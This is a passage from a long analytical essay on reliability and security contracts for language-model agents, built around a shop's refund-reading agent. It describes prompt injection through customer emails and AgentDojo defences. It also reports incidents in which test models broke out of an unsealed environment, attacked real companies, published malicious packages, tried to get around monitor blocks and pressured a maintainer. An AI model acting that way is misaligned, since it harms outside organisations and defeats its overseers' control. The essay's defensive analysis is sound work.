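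The trigger tests used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, with at most ten attempts at each fault, so they show that a fault can occur, but not how often it would occur with the model each system normally uses. For 15 of the 22 faults that did not trigger, the model or its provider's safety system declined to produce the harmful output, though a different model might have produced it.

### Form and meaning

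The study supports the sceptic in one important respect. Developers wrote many checks on whether a program could read a reply, but far fewer on whether the program should act on it. The most common kind of code after a call, with 557 instances, extracted or tidied up part of the reply, while only 114 checks compared a value with a list or a range. Of the clauses that programs applied after a call, 97% used code, but programs failed to meet 72% of the clauses expected at that point, a larger share than at any other.

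The 38 successful fixes do not answer the objection about meaning either, because they provide little evidence about whether code could enforce a clause such as G7. The researchers selected the faults for their effect on security, so a fault such as misunderstanding an honest customer's complaint and offering a poor solution would usually not have qualified.

But the objection does not explain why developers left 268 checkable clauses about form to the prompt, or why they seldom removed capabilities that a component did not need. Some expected clauses called for the component to lack the means to break them, but only 25% of these had that protection. Developers used a code check instead for 40% and a prompt instruction for 8%. Call sites whose outputs steered the program or ran as code relied on the prompt for 20.5% of their implemented clauses, almost the same as the 22.1% at other sites.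 The fixes would have had much less to correct if developers had left clauses to the model only when no program could check them.

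## Whether the assumptions can be made to hold

Checks on a model's output don't control its input. The refund reader guarantees the right order and amount only when all five of its assumptions hold. The hardest to secure is A3, that no part of the email is meant to make the model depart from the shop's instructions.

### Why text is harder to check than a number

A program can reject a refund of minus thirty euros because the rule for a valid amount does not depend on anyone's intent. But when an email contains the sentence "Your colleague Anna has already approved a full refund", the claim may be true, mistaken or invented to influence the model, and no program can tell which from the email alone.

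Databases have a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for data, such as a name. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from commands. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that current models do not enforce a security boundary between the two.

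The shop also has less control over A3 than over its guarantees. If a guarantee fails, the shop can replace its model or improve the wrapper. But A3 depends on customers, whom the shop cannot replace, and a few of them stand to gain when it is false.

### What the shop can do about A3

If the shop dropped the assumption, the reader would have to meet its guarantees on every email, including hostile ones, so the shop could keep G1 to G5 but would have to give up G6 and G7. A contract that assumes nothing about its inputs can still be useful. Garby and colleagues prove a version of their labelled-data theorem that holds even when an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. In this version, a program can remove the "untrusted" label from a value without weakening the protection of secrets. A hostile email might then change the size of a refund, but it could not get another customer's address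 sent out through a tool that refuses secret data.

A detector could also check the assumption on entry by reading each email before the reader does. Suppose one email in a thousand is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 2% of honest emails. Out of 10,000 emails, it would flag nine attacks and about 200 honest emails, and let one attack through. The shop's employees would have to read all the flagged emails. The attacker can also keep rewriting the email until it passes. Garby and colleagues say that inspecting content in this way "guarantees nothing", because each new detector leads to a new evasion. A detector may still be worth having if it makes fraud harder, but it can't support a guarantee that must hold for every email.

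The sender could also guarantee the clause. This is normal inside a system, where the look-up tool guarantees what the reader assumes about prices. Customers have no comparable contract. The shop's terms of sale may help it recover money later, but they do not stop the payment.

A program can, however, control which component receives outside text. Garby and colleagues describe a design by Simon Willison that uses two models. One plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly. The other reads that data and can only return values. A3 holds for the planning model because the surrounding program never passes it an email. The reading model still receives every email, and if it returns a wrong amount, that amount can end up in a refund.

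Bensalem and colleagues point out that one agent can mislead another without sending an openly malicious instruction, for instance by passing on facts chosen to suggest a false conclusion. They propose an extra layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. This would establish who authorised the instruction, but not whether the accompanying facts were selected fairly.

Finally, the shop can limit the harm the reader can do when A3 is false. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC recommends concentrating on this because developers may never be able to prevent such attacks completely. The refund limit in G4 already works this way. The shop could go further and let the reader pay at most €20 without an employee's approval. A successful trick would then cost the shop at most €20 per email, but employees would have to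 approve every honest claim for more.

### Blocking attacks in recorded runs

Xiao and colleagues tested a defence of this last kind on AgentDojo. The benchmark hides an attacker's text in the results an agent receives from its tools, such as emails, calendar entries and search results, and measures how often the agent does what the attacker wants. The researchers replayed recorded runs of 22 models and had ContrAgent check each tool call before the point where it originally ran.

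ContrAgent checked the target of any call that would change something outside the agent. It blocked the call if the target came from a tool result rather than the user's request and was missing from a list of legitimate targets for the task. It did not try to recognise attacks. For example, if a user asked an agent to pay the rent and a tool result contained an unrelated account number, ContrAgent would block a payment to that account, whatever had persuaded the agent to propose it.

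Across all the models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and ContrAgent wrongly interfered with 0.8% of legitimate work. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Xiao and colleagues also compared ContrAgent with other defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| Marking outside text in the prompt | 41.7% | 75.0% |
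| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% |
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | 7.95% | 41.9% |
| Model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% |
| LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system | 1.75% | Not reported |

The classifier, which checks the assumption on entry, stopped more attacks than ContrAgent but also prevented the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. Removing unneeded tools stopped more attacks than ContrAgent without reducing the number of completed tasks any further. But it cannot stop attacks that need only the tools the task requires, and it takes about half a second per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent. Only the success rates for ContrAgent are new measurements, as the others were published earlier.

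In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the agent's written reply. A3 had failed in these runs, but a contract about tool calls covers neither kind of harm. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call in which every value was legitimate, so the monitor had no suspicious target to block. If these shares apply to the 5.3%, harmful calls got past ContrAgent in about 1% of attacked runs.

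The contracts relied heavily on the list of legitimate targets. Xiao and colleagues wrote the contracts without knowledge of the attacks, but they took the list from the benchmark's default data and its description of what each task should change. A real agent has no such description. The shop could supply a list for refunds, since the only legitimate target is the card used to pay for the order. But if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the right account number may appear only in that file, where an attacker could have changed it.

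Replaying old runs also limits the result, because the recorded agent cannot react to being blocked. The researchers counted the attack as stopped and the task as failed at the first block. A live agent might still finish the user's task, or it might try the harmful action another way. The second possibility is realistic. In tests for Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 often tried to get around a different monitor's blocks, although its attempts were simple and the monitor usually blocked them too.

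The attacks in the recordings were not designed to defeat ContrAgent. It identifies untrusted values by matching them against tool results, so it can miss a value that the model has rewritten.

Another version of ContrAgent did much better, with 1.7% of attacks succeeding across all models and 0.79% for GPT-4o. Xiao and colleagues extracted its "trace-learned" contracts from recordings of the attacks, including the attackers' chosen recipients. They then scored the contracts on the same attacks, holding none out for testing. The figures therefore show how well the contracts block the attacks used to create them, and Xiao and colleagues present them only as a diagnostic.

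### A sealed environment that was open

An assumption can also fail without an attacker. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The model's task in each test was to find hidden data by breaking into a fictional company's machine. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

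Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the main incidents.

A contract for the model in these tests might have had one assumption and one guarantee:

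- **A:** nothing the model sends can reach a system outside the exercise.
- **G:** the model harms no system outside the exercise.

If A holds, the model cannot break G, so A ⊆ G. Then G ∪ ¬A contains every possible trace, and any model meets the contract, however it behaves. The safety of outsiders then depends entirely on whoever has to seal the environment. The real prompts required no more than this of the models, since none stated which systems were in scope.

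On this reading, the environment, not the models, broke the contract. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither knew about the connection until the July review. A written contract between the two companies could have stated who guaranteed the isolation and who had to check it before each test.

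In its first account, Anthropic similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it decided this had been too generous. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of them were probably signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by clear recognition of such signs. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

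The contract above cannot express this criticism, because the guarantee is vacuous once A is false. The companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to the test, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Knowing that the environment was at fault helps Anthropic and Irregular decide what to repair, but it does not reduce the harm to the other companies. To protect them, the model's contract needs a guarantee that still applies when the isolation fails, such as "the model acts only on the systems named in its task".

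Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording turns the clause from an assumption into a guarantee, which the model can keep or break whether or not it has internet access.

But the guarantee would rest only on a prompt, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that Mythos 5 would not reliably meet it. The researchers restarted the model from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was at the end of its context, but only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder.

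Correcting the false belief did not reliably help either. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as without those signs. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet made it abandon that route, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

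In one test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The false statement about the network therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on a prompt. In a simulated version of the test in which Mythos 5 had published the package, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

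Many agent contracts lack a clause that lets the agent end a task without penalty if its environment fails. The budget contracts of Ye and Tan, for example, have no outcome for a failed environment. One experiment suggests that such a clause could help. An internal research model's target machine shut down during a test, and the model went looking for other targets and broke into an outside company's system. When researchers reran the test and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up within four turns every time.

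The agent should not be the only one to decide whether its assumption has failed, since separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence much better than the copy working on the task. A monitor should not trust the agent's own account either. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model insisted that everything was simulated, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning.

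Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to run a monitor that stops the test if the model leaves its scope. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when the intended target is missing.

### Contracts that fail gradually

In all these contracts, even the smallest breach of an assumption cancels the guarantees that depend on it. If the look-up tool reports €81 for an €80 order, A4 is false, and G4 no longer limits the refund at all. Bensalem and colleagues propose robust contracts instead, in which a breach up to some tolerance ε weakens the guarantee at most in proportion. One way to write this is to let a be the distance of a trace from satisfying the assumption, and g its distance from satisfying the guarantee. The contract then requires:

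g ≤ K × a, whenever a ≤ ε

The constant K limits how much damage each unit of error can do. For the refund limit, K can be 1, because if the tool reports a price €5 too high, the wrapper can allow a refund at most €5 too large. When a is 0, g must also be 0, which is the ordinary contract.

This works for prices because everyone agrees on the distance between €80 and €85, but emails have no such measure. Counting changed words would make "I did receive the second lamp" and "I did not receive the second lamp" look close, though the customer may be due nothing in one case and the full price in the other. It would also make a complaint look far from a complete rewording of it, even when the amount due is the same.

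Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Logics that measure how badly a system breaks a rule rely on quantities such as time and sensor readings, where the distance between two values is already defined. Some methods can certify that a language model tolerates small changes to the tokens in its input, but they do not establish whether two texts or plans mean the same thing.

For the refund reader, a useful distance measure would place two emails close together only if the amounts due were similar. Calculating that distance would require already knowing a good deal about how the amount depends on the email, which the shop cannot write down for G7.

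The same difficulty affects A5, the assumption that incoming emails resemble the tested ones. Bensalem and colleagues want to treat gradual change in an agent's surroundings as a partial breach of its assumptions, and for an average guarantee there is an exact rule. Let D(x) be the probability of email x in the tests and D′(x) its probability now. Their distance is:

t = ½ Σ |D(x) − D′(x)|, where the sum runs over every possible email x

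If the reader succeeded with average probability p on the tested mix, it succeeds with average probability at least p − t on the new one. In the worst case, it correctly handled every email that has become rarer and fails on every email that has replaced them. With p = 0.983 and t = 0.05, the shop could still promise a success probability of 0.933.

But the shop can't measure t by comparing emails directly. Almost every email is unique, so even two samples from the same week would share hardly any emails, and t would appear close to 1. To get a sensible figure, the shop would have to group emails that mean the same thing for a refund, which again requires a measure of meaning. Grouping them by product would be easy, but the rule would then hold only if the reader's success rate for each product stayed the same.

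Bensalem and colleagues accept that some breaches are too serious for a gradual reduction. If their care robot leaves the conditions it is certified for, the system still has to detect this and respond. The open connection in Anthropic's tests was a breach of that kind. A single wrong setting caused it, and the harm a model could do through the connection did not depend on how small the mistake was.

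## Whether measured guarantees combine across components

The mix of inputs can also shift inside a system, because one component's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose the shop puts a sorting agent in front of its refund reader. The sorting agent settles simple claims with a standard form and forwards the rest with the customer's account number. It attaches the right account 95% of the time, and the reader recorded the right refund in 95.1% of its tests. The shop wants to know how often both will be right.

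The usual method is to multiply the rates, which gives about 0.90. Bhardwaj uses this rule for chains of agents and includes the probability that each handover works. If five agents each keep their contracts with probability 0.95 and each of the four handovers works with probability 0.98, the result is 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.714. Whether this is a valid lower bound depends on what the individual rates mean.

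### When the rates can be multiplied

Multiplying is valid if the second component has a per-input guarantee, which covers every input that its assumption allows. Let a be the probability that component A keeps its promise, and suppose that component B then receives an allowed input. Let α(x) be the probability that A keeps its promise and passes on the input x, so the values of α(x) add up to a. Let s(x) be the probability that B succeeds on x. If s(x) ≥ b for every allowed x, then:

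P(both succeed) = Σ α(x) s(x) ≥ b Σ α(x) = ab

This requires B to make its own random draws, so that A can influence B's result only through x. A and B can run the same model, because a model's blind spots are inputs on which s(x) is low, and b already allows for the worst of them.

An average guarantee does not support this step. Suppose the reader gets 99% of easy emails right and 60% of hard ones. The shop tested it on a mix with 90% easy emails, which gives the rate above:

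0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951

But the sorting agent settles most of the simple claims itself, so half of the emails it forwards are hard:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.795

If the sorting agent is equally accurate on easy and hard emails, both agents are right with probability 0.95 × 0.795, or about 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the product of the tested rates. Neither agent has become worse at any kind of email, and the sorting agent has done what the shop wanted. Bhardwaj's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that B succeeds with at least its stated probability whenever it receives a correct input. A per-input guarantee meets that assumption, but an average success rate may not, because it also depends on which correct inputs arrive.

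Testers can report a separate rate for each class of input instead of a single average. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, estimate failure rates by class and then weight them by the mix of inputs the system receives in use. The shop can still promise 0.795 if it knows only that at most half of the forwarded emails are hard, and 0.60 if it knows nothing about the mix. The general rule for a changed mix, which subtracts the distance between the two mixes, would give only 0.551 in the first case, because it allows for a reader that fails on every additional hard email.

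However, the shop has to be able to recognise the classes. Tunctürk and colleagues tested models that read hazard statements from official web pages about chemicals, and they divided the substances into those with one statement and those with several. Nobody can sort a new substance this way without already knowing the right answer. The rate within each class must also stay the same, as it must when the shop groups emails by product.

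### Bounds that do not need independence

A simpler rule uses only each component's success rate. If m components have rates p₁ to pₘ, their failure rates are 1 − p₁ to 1 − pₘ. The probability that at least one fails cannot be greater than the sum of these, so:

P(all succeed) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)

This lower bound holds however the failures are related, but it becomes useless when the components fail often or there are many of them. For m components, the bound is zero whenever the average success rate is at most 1 − 1/m. It is zero, for example, for four components that each succeed 75% of the time, or for twenty that each succeed 95% of the time.

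The rule also needs each component's rate on the inputs it actually receives. With the tested rates of 0.95 and 0.951, it gives a guarantee of 0.901 for the sorting agent and the reader together, still far above the true figure of about 0.76. With the reader's rate on forwarded emails, it gives 0.745, just below the true figure.

The confidence levels combine in a similar way. If the shop has established each of two rates with 95% confidence, it can be only 90% confident that both are correct. To claim the combined bound with 95% confidence, it should establish each rate with 97.5% confidence, which takes more tests. Code that always meets its contract has a rate of 1, so the shop can add an enforced refund limit or a correct payment component without weakening the bound or lowering the confidence level.

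The chain rule of probability gives an exact figure instead of a bound:

P(all succeed) = P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds, given that 1 did) × P(3 succeeds, given that 1 and 2 did) × …

To measure the later factors, the shop has to run the components together and look only at the runs in which the earlier ones succeeded. But once it runs them together, it can count how often the whole system succeeds directly. The factors still help it find the weakest stage. If it replaces only the last component, it has to remeasure only the last factor, though replacing the first may change all of them. In a long or unreliable chain, few runs reach the last stage with everything before it correct, so the shop has little data for estimating the last factor.

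Bensalem and colleagues apply these rules to their care robot. Its three layers, measured separately, have illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs, and all three fail together in 0.4%.

| Calculation | Result | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rates, minus 2 | 0.770 | Valid lower bound |
| Product of the rates | 0.787 | Correct only under independence |
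| Sum rule plus two of the three pairs | 0.810 | Valid lower bound |
| Sum rule plus all three pairs, minus the triple | 0.826 | Exact for these figures |
| Sum rule plus all three pairs | 0.830 | Upper bound |
| Chain rule with the paper's conditional rates | 0.857 | Inconsistent with the other figures |

Bensalem and colleagues present 0.830 as a lower bound, but the exact value is 0.826. Their formula subtracts the failures of each layer and adds back the failures shared by each pair of layers. When all three layers fail, the three failures and three pairs cancel, so the formula counts the run as a success. Adding back only two of the pairs would give a valid lower bound, but the paper does not include it. The chain-rule figure of 0.857 is also too high, because the paper's conditional rates are inconsistent with its other figures. With consistent rates, the chain rule gives 0.826.

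### An experiment with shared models

In the sequel to Bhardwaj's paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues test whether agents really do fail independently. The framework has four conditions for connecting agent A to agent B:

- A's outputs have a type that B accepts.
- A's final state and the condition on the handover together imply B's preconditions.
- A's rules permit no action that B's rules forbid.
- If A has to recover from a broken soft clause, the resulting state still satisfies B's preconditions.

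The third condition is stricter than necessary. If the sorting agent may read customers' addresses and the refund reader may not, their contracts fail the condition even if no address ever reaches the refund reader.

These four conditions are enough for agents that always meet their contracts. To multiply success rates, the framework adds an independence condition:

P(B succeeds, given that A succeeded and the handover worked) = P(B succeeds, given that the handover worked)

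The framework's software calculates the product without checking any of the five conditions. Even when the independence condition holds, a changed mix can make the product wrong. In the sorting example, the reader's success on a forwarded email does not depend on whether the account number is right, but the product of the tested rates is still wrong.

The main experiment had 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. Six generators produced the missions, which included adding up orders, applying refund policies and checking transactions against limits. Ordinary code scored every result, so no judging model could introduce errors of its own. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis in advance. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model, a smaller one from the same company,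 or one from a different company, with 6,000 missions each:

| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 107 |

When the same model filled both roles, both agents failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing after the first has failed with its odds of failing after the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the failures were independent.

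Using a different model reduced the association significantly, but the two agents still failed together 1.9 to 2.4 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Using a model from a different company made no further reliable difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that the association would fall at each step, but report that it did not. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would explain, and warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is.

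In a chain, a bad handover can make the second agent fail, so the association between the agents' failures need not come from shared weaknesses. Two smaller experiments addressed this by giving the same mission to agents that never saw each other's work. Those agents also failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. As before, using different models weakened the association, but using models from different companies made no consistent difference. In one of these experiments, one pair of agents ran Mistral Small in all three conditions. The association between their failures did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, which makes it less likely that something other than the change of model caused the differences.

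Much of the association may come from the tasks. Suppose the shop gives each email from its original test mix to two copies of the refund reader, whose errors are independent within each class. The copies fail on 1% of easy emails and 40% of hard ones, or 4.9% overall. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail on 0.24% of emails. In fact both fail on 1.6%:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.40² = 0.016

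That is nearly seven times as often, although the only weakness the copies share is that the same emails are hard for them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models on reasoning about their teammates, partly in the card game Hanabi. Differences in difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Using a second model can remove the joint errors that come from sharing a model, but not those that come from hard tasks.

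The 18,000 missions are limited evidence about current systems. The models were small or medium-sized and failed often, and their replies could not exceed 160 tokens. Ministral is also weaker than Mistral Small, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a worse one. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote both the contracts and the scoring code, and Bhardwaj's company develops the software they tested.

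Another test used a stronger model, Grok 4.5, as the first agent. Grok 4.5 failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, but the second agent also failed on all 33. If the failures were independent, the two agents would have failed together on about two missions. Bad handovers may explain much of this overlap, so the test shows that the association can persist when failures are rare, but not that the models have the same weaknesses.

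### Chains and backups

Whether dependence helps or harms a system depends on how it combines its components. With the same model in both roles, the results were:

| | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

Both figures are about 21.6 percentage points higher than independence predicts. The gaps are equal because, with each agent's own failure rate fixed, each additional mission on which both fail means one more on which both succeed. When both agents must succeed, as in a chain, multiplying their success rates therefore understates the system's reliability. When one agent is meant to catch the other's failures, the system fails only if both do, so multiplying their failure rates understates the risk.

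Bhardwaj and colleagues prove both statements but confuse them in their summary. They describe multiplying reliabilities along a pipeline and then say that the error "runs against the operator", which is true only of backups. In one hypothesis, they also call the product unsafe because observed reliability exceeds it, but this makes the product a safe lower bound for a chain. The first paper had the same problem, calling the product optimistic for agents with a shared model in one remark and conservative under positive correlation in another. The second remark is right for a two-agent chain if the rates come from the inputs that the agents actually receive.

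This also resolves an apparent conflict with Bensalem and colleagues, who write that under positive correlation, assuming independence "overestimates the joint failure probability". Their robot is safe only if all three layers keep their guarantees, so the relevant probability is that of at least one layer failing. Assuming independence overestimates that probability when layers tend to fail together, but underestimates the probability that all the layers fail at once. The latter is the usual meaning of joint failure and the one that matters when a later layer has to catch an earlier layer's mistake.

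When components are reliable, assuming that their failures are independent makes little difference for a chain but a large one for a backup. Suppose one agent succeeds 98% of the time and another 98.3%. If both must succeed, the chain succeeds 96.33% of the time under independence and at least 96.30% without it. But if the second agent is a backup for the first, both fail in 0.034% of cases under independence and in up to 1.7% without it, which is 50 times as often. The backup case applies to a shop that adds a second model to judge the refund reader's records.

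Voting lies between these cases, since a majority vote among three models can tolerate one failure but not two. Tunctürk and colleagues gave pages about nine substances to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with ten runs per substance for each model. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini failed in 7 of 87 usable runs, and Qwen failed in 30 of 90. The majority vote failed in 1 of 90 runs, so it protected the system from Qwen's failures but was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone.

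Calculating the vote's failure rate from the separate results, assuming independence, gave a range of 3.6% to 6.2%, while estimating it directly from the votes gave 1.2% to 5.0%. Assuming independence therefore produced a more cautious estimate here, but repeated runs on only nine substances cannot show whether it would do so elsewhere.

The program or model that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and the voting models produce a wrong majority with probability w, the system fails with probability:

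v + (1 − v) w

Adding more voters can reduce w but not v. With v at 5%, the vote lost most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model. In their experiments, Bhardwaj and colleagues combined the agents' results with ordinary code, which could not share the agents' mistakes. Many systems use another language model for this step, and its failures may be correlated with those of the agents it judges.

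### A lower bound from measured pairs

The sum rule does not use data on how often components succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this data to get a better lower bound, without assuming anything about how the components depend on each other. Suppose three agents each succeed on 600 of 1,000 missions and every pair succeeds together on 465, but the shop does not know on how many missions all three succeed.

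The first agent's 600 successes include 465 that it shares with the second and 465 that it shares with the third. These two groups must overlap on at least 465 + 465 − 600 = 330 missions, so all three agents succeed on at least 330. They cannot succeed together on more than 465, because no pair does. Both extremes are possible:

| Missions on which | Lowest possible success | Highest possible success |
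|---|---|---|
| All three agents succeed | 330 | 465 |
| Exactly two succeed | 405 | 0 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0 | 405 |
| None succeeds | 265 | 130 |

Independence would predict that all three agents succeed on 216 missions, and the sum rule gives a bound of zero. The last row shows the opposite error for backups. Independence predicts that all three agents fail on 64 missions, but the pairs show that the true number is at least 130.

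For more agents, a computer finds the lower bound by linear programming. Each of the 2ᵐ combinations of success and failure among m agents has an unknown probability. These probabilities must add up to 1 and agree with the measured rates. The program finds the smallest probability that all the agents succeed under these constraints. Since the measured rates come from a sample, the program lets each rate vary within a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that they all contain their true rates simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the lower bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

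Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this with four agents that ran the same model on 717 missions. From the success rates of each agent and each pair, the program calculated a guarantee that all four would succeed at least 24.55% of the time. Adding the rates for every group of three raised the guarantee to 41.16%. All four actually succeeded on 53.28% of the missions. Most of the remaining gap is an allowance for sampling error. If the measured rates had been exact, the individual and pair rates alone would have guaranteed 50.8%.

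The rise from 24.55% to 41.16% shows the value of more detailed records, but the shop wouldn't need this method for these missions. All four agents had run on every mission, so it could count the complete successes directly. A standard confidence bound on that count is about 50%, better than 41.16%. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct count whenever the complete system has run. Their method is useful when, for example, different teams have tested overlapping groups of agents on the same kind of mission but no one has run all the agents together.

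The number of combinations also doubles with each added agent, from 16 for four agents to about 10¹⁵ for fifty. For a long chain, the shop would need to bound parts of the chain separately, and it would lose some precision when it combined the bounds.

### When more data make an estimate worse

An engineer who wants a single estimate instead of a range as wide as 330 to 465 commonly assumes that one hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the mission, affects all the agents. The engineer estimates the strength of this factor from the pairs and then calculates how often all three agents succeed. A Gaussian one-factor copula, a standard model of this kind, gives 392 missions in 1,000 for the example.

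But the pairs are equally compatible with 330. If 330 is the true figure, more data will not reveal the error, because the individual and pair rates will keep matching the model. The engineer's confidence interval will shrink around 392, and once its lower end rises above 330, the supposed lower bound will almost always be too high.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this with 200 repetitions at each sample size. A valid 95% lower bound should be at or below the true success rate about 95% of the time. The fitted model's bound was at or below the true rate in 36% of repetitions with 250 missions, 7% with 500, 3% with 1,000 and 1% with 2,000. When the single-factor assumption was true, the same bound held in 94–96% of repetitions. The linear-programming bound held in all 1,600 repetitions across both cases.

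The simulation used the worst case that the pairs allow, so it does not show that real agents behave this way. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) offers some evidence that such statistical models can also fail in practice. On 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), all 67 frontier language models tested were wrong, while a statistical model with a single hidden factor predicted 2.1%. With so few problems, the true share could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the prediction. A company that used the fitted model to plan its backups would have expected them all to fail together less than half as often as they did.

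## Whether tested behaviour predicts deployed behaviour

All of these bounds come from tests, so they apply to a deployed system only if its components still behave as they did in testing. Their behaviour can change even if the incoming emails stay the same. The provider may replace the model, a session may run longer than any in the tests, or the model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

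### A new model behind the same code

The company that hosts the refund reader's model could replace it but keep the old version label. Assumption A1, which fixes the model version, would then be false, even though the shop's prompt, code and tools had stayed the same. G6 and G7 depend on A1, so the contract would no longer guarantee the right order or the right amount.

Under the refinement rule, the shop could accept the new model without rechecking the rest of the system only if the reader then assumed no more and guaranteed no less than before. The provider cannot establish this because it does not know the shop's contract. Even if it publishes higher benchmark scores, a model that improves on average can still get worse at a particular clause. In Bhardwaj's main experiment with financial advisers, the small and cheap GPT-4o-mini kept every hard clause, while the more capable Claude Opus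 4.6 scored 94.6%. However, GPT-4o-mini was also the judge. A team that switched from Llama 3.3 70B to Mistral Large 3 would have gone from almost no hard violations to about four per session.

Successive models from one developer can differ just as much. In July 2026, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead:

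| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out these attacks more often than earlier models in the same kind of simulation. The institute found this increase before the model's public release. A developer who had tested an agent with GPT-5.5 and then moved to GPT-6 Astra could not have relied on the old result.

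### What the shop has to measure again

The wrapper still enforces G1 to G5 after the switch. Part of the work on G6 and G7 also carries over, because the order a customer is writing about does not depend on which model reads the email. If employees wrote down the right order and amount for each of the 1,000 test emails, instead of only marking the old model's records as right or wrong, a program can score any new model against their answers. The labelling took about 33 hours, but testing a new model takes only 1,000 model calls. The labelled amounts stay valid until the shop changes its refund policy.

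The old model's success rate does not carry over to the new model, and neither do figures that depended on the old model's mistakes. A second model that judges the records and caught 80% of the old model's errors may catch fewer of the new model's. The shop also has to remeasure how often the reader and any backup fail together.

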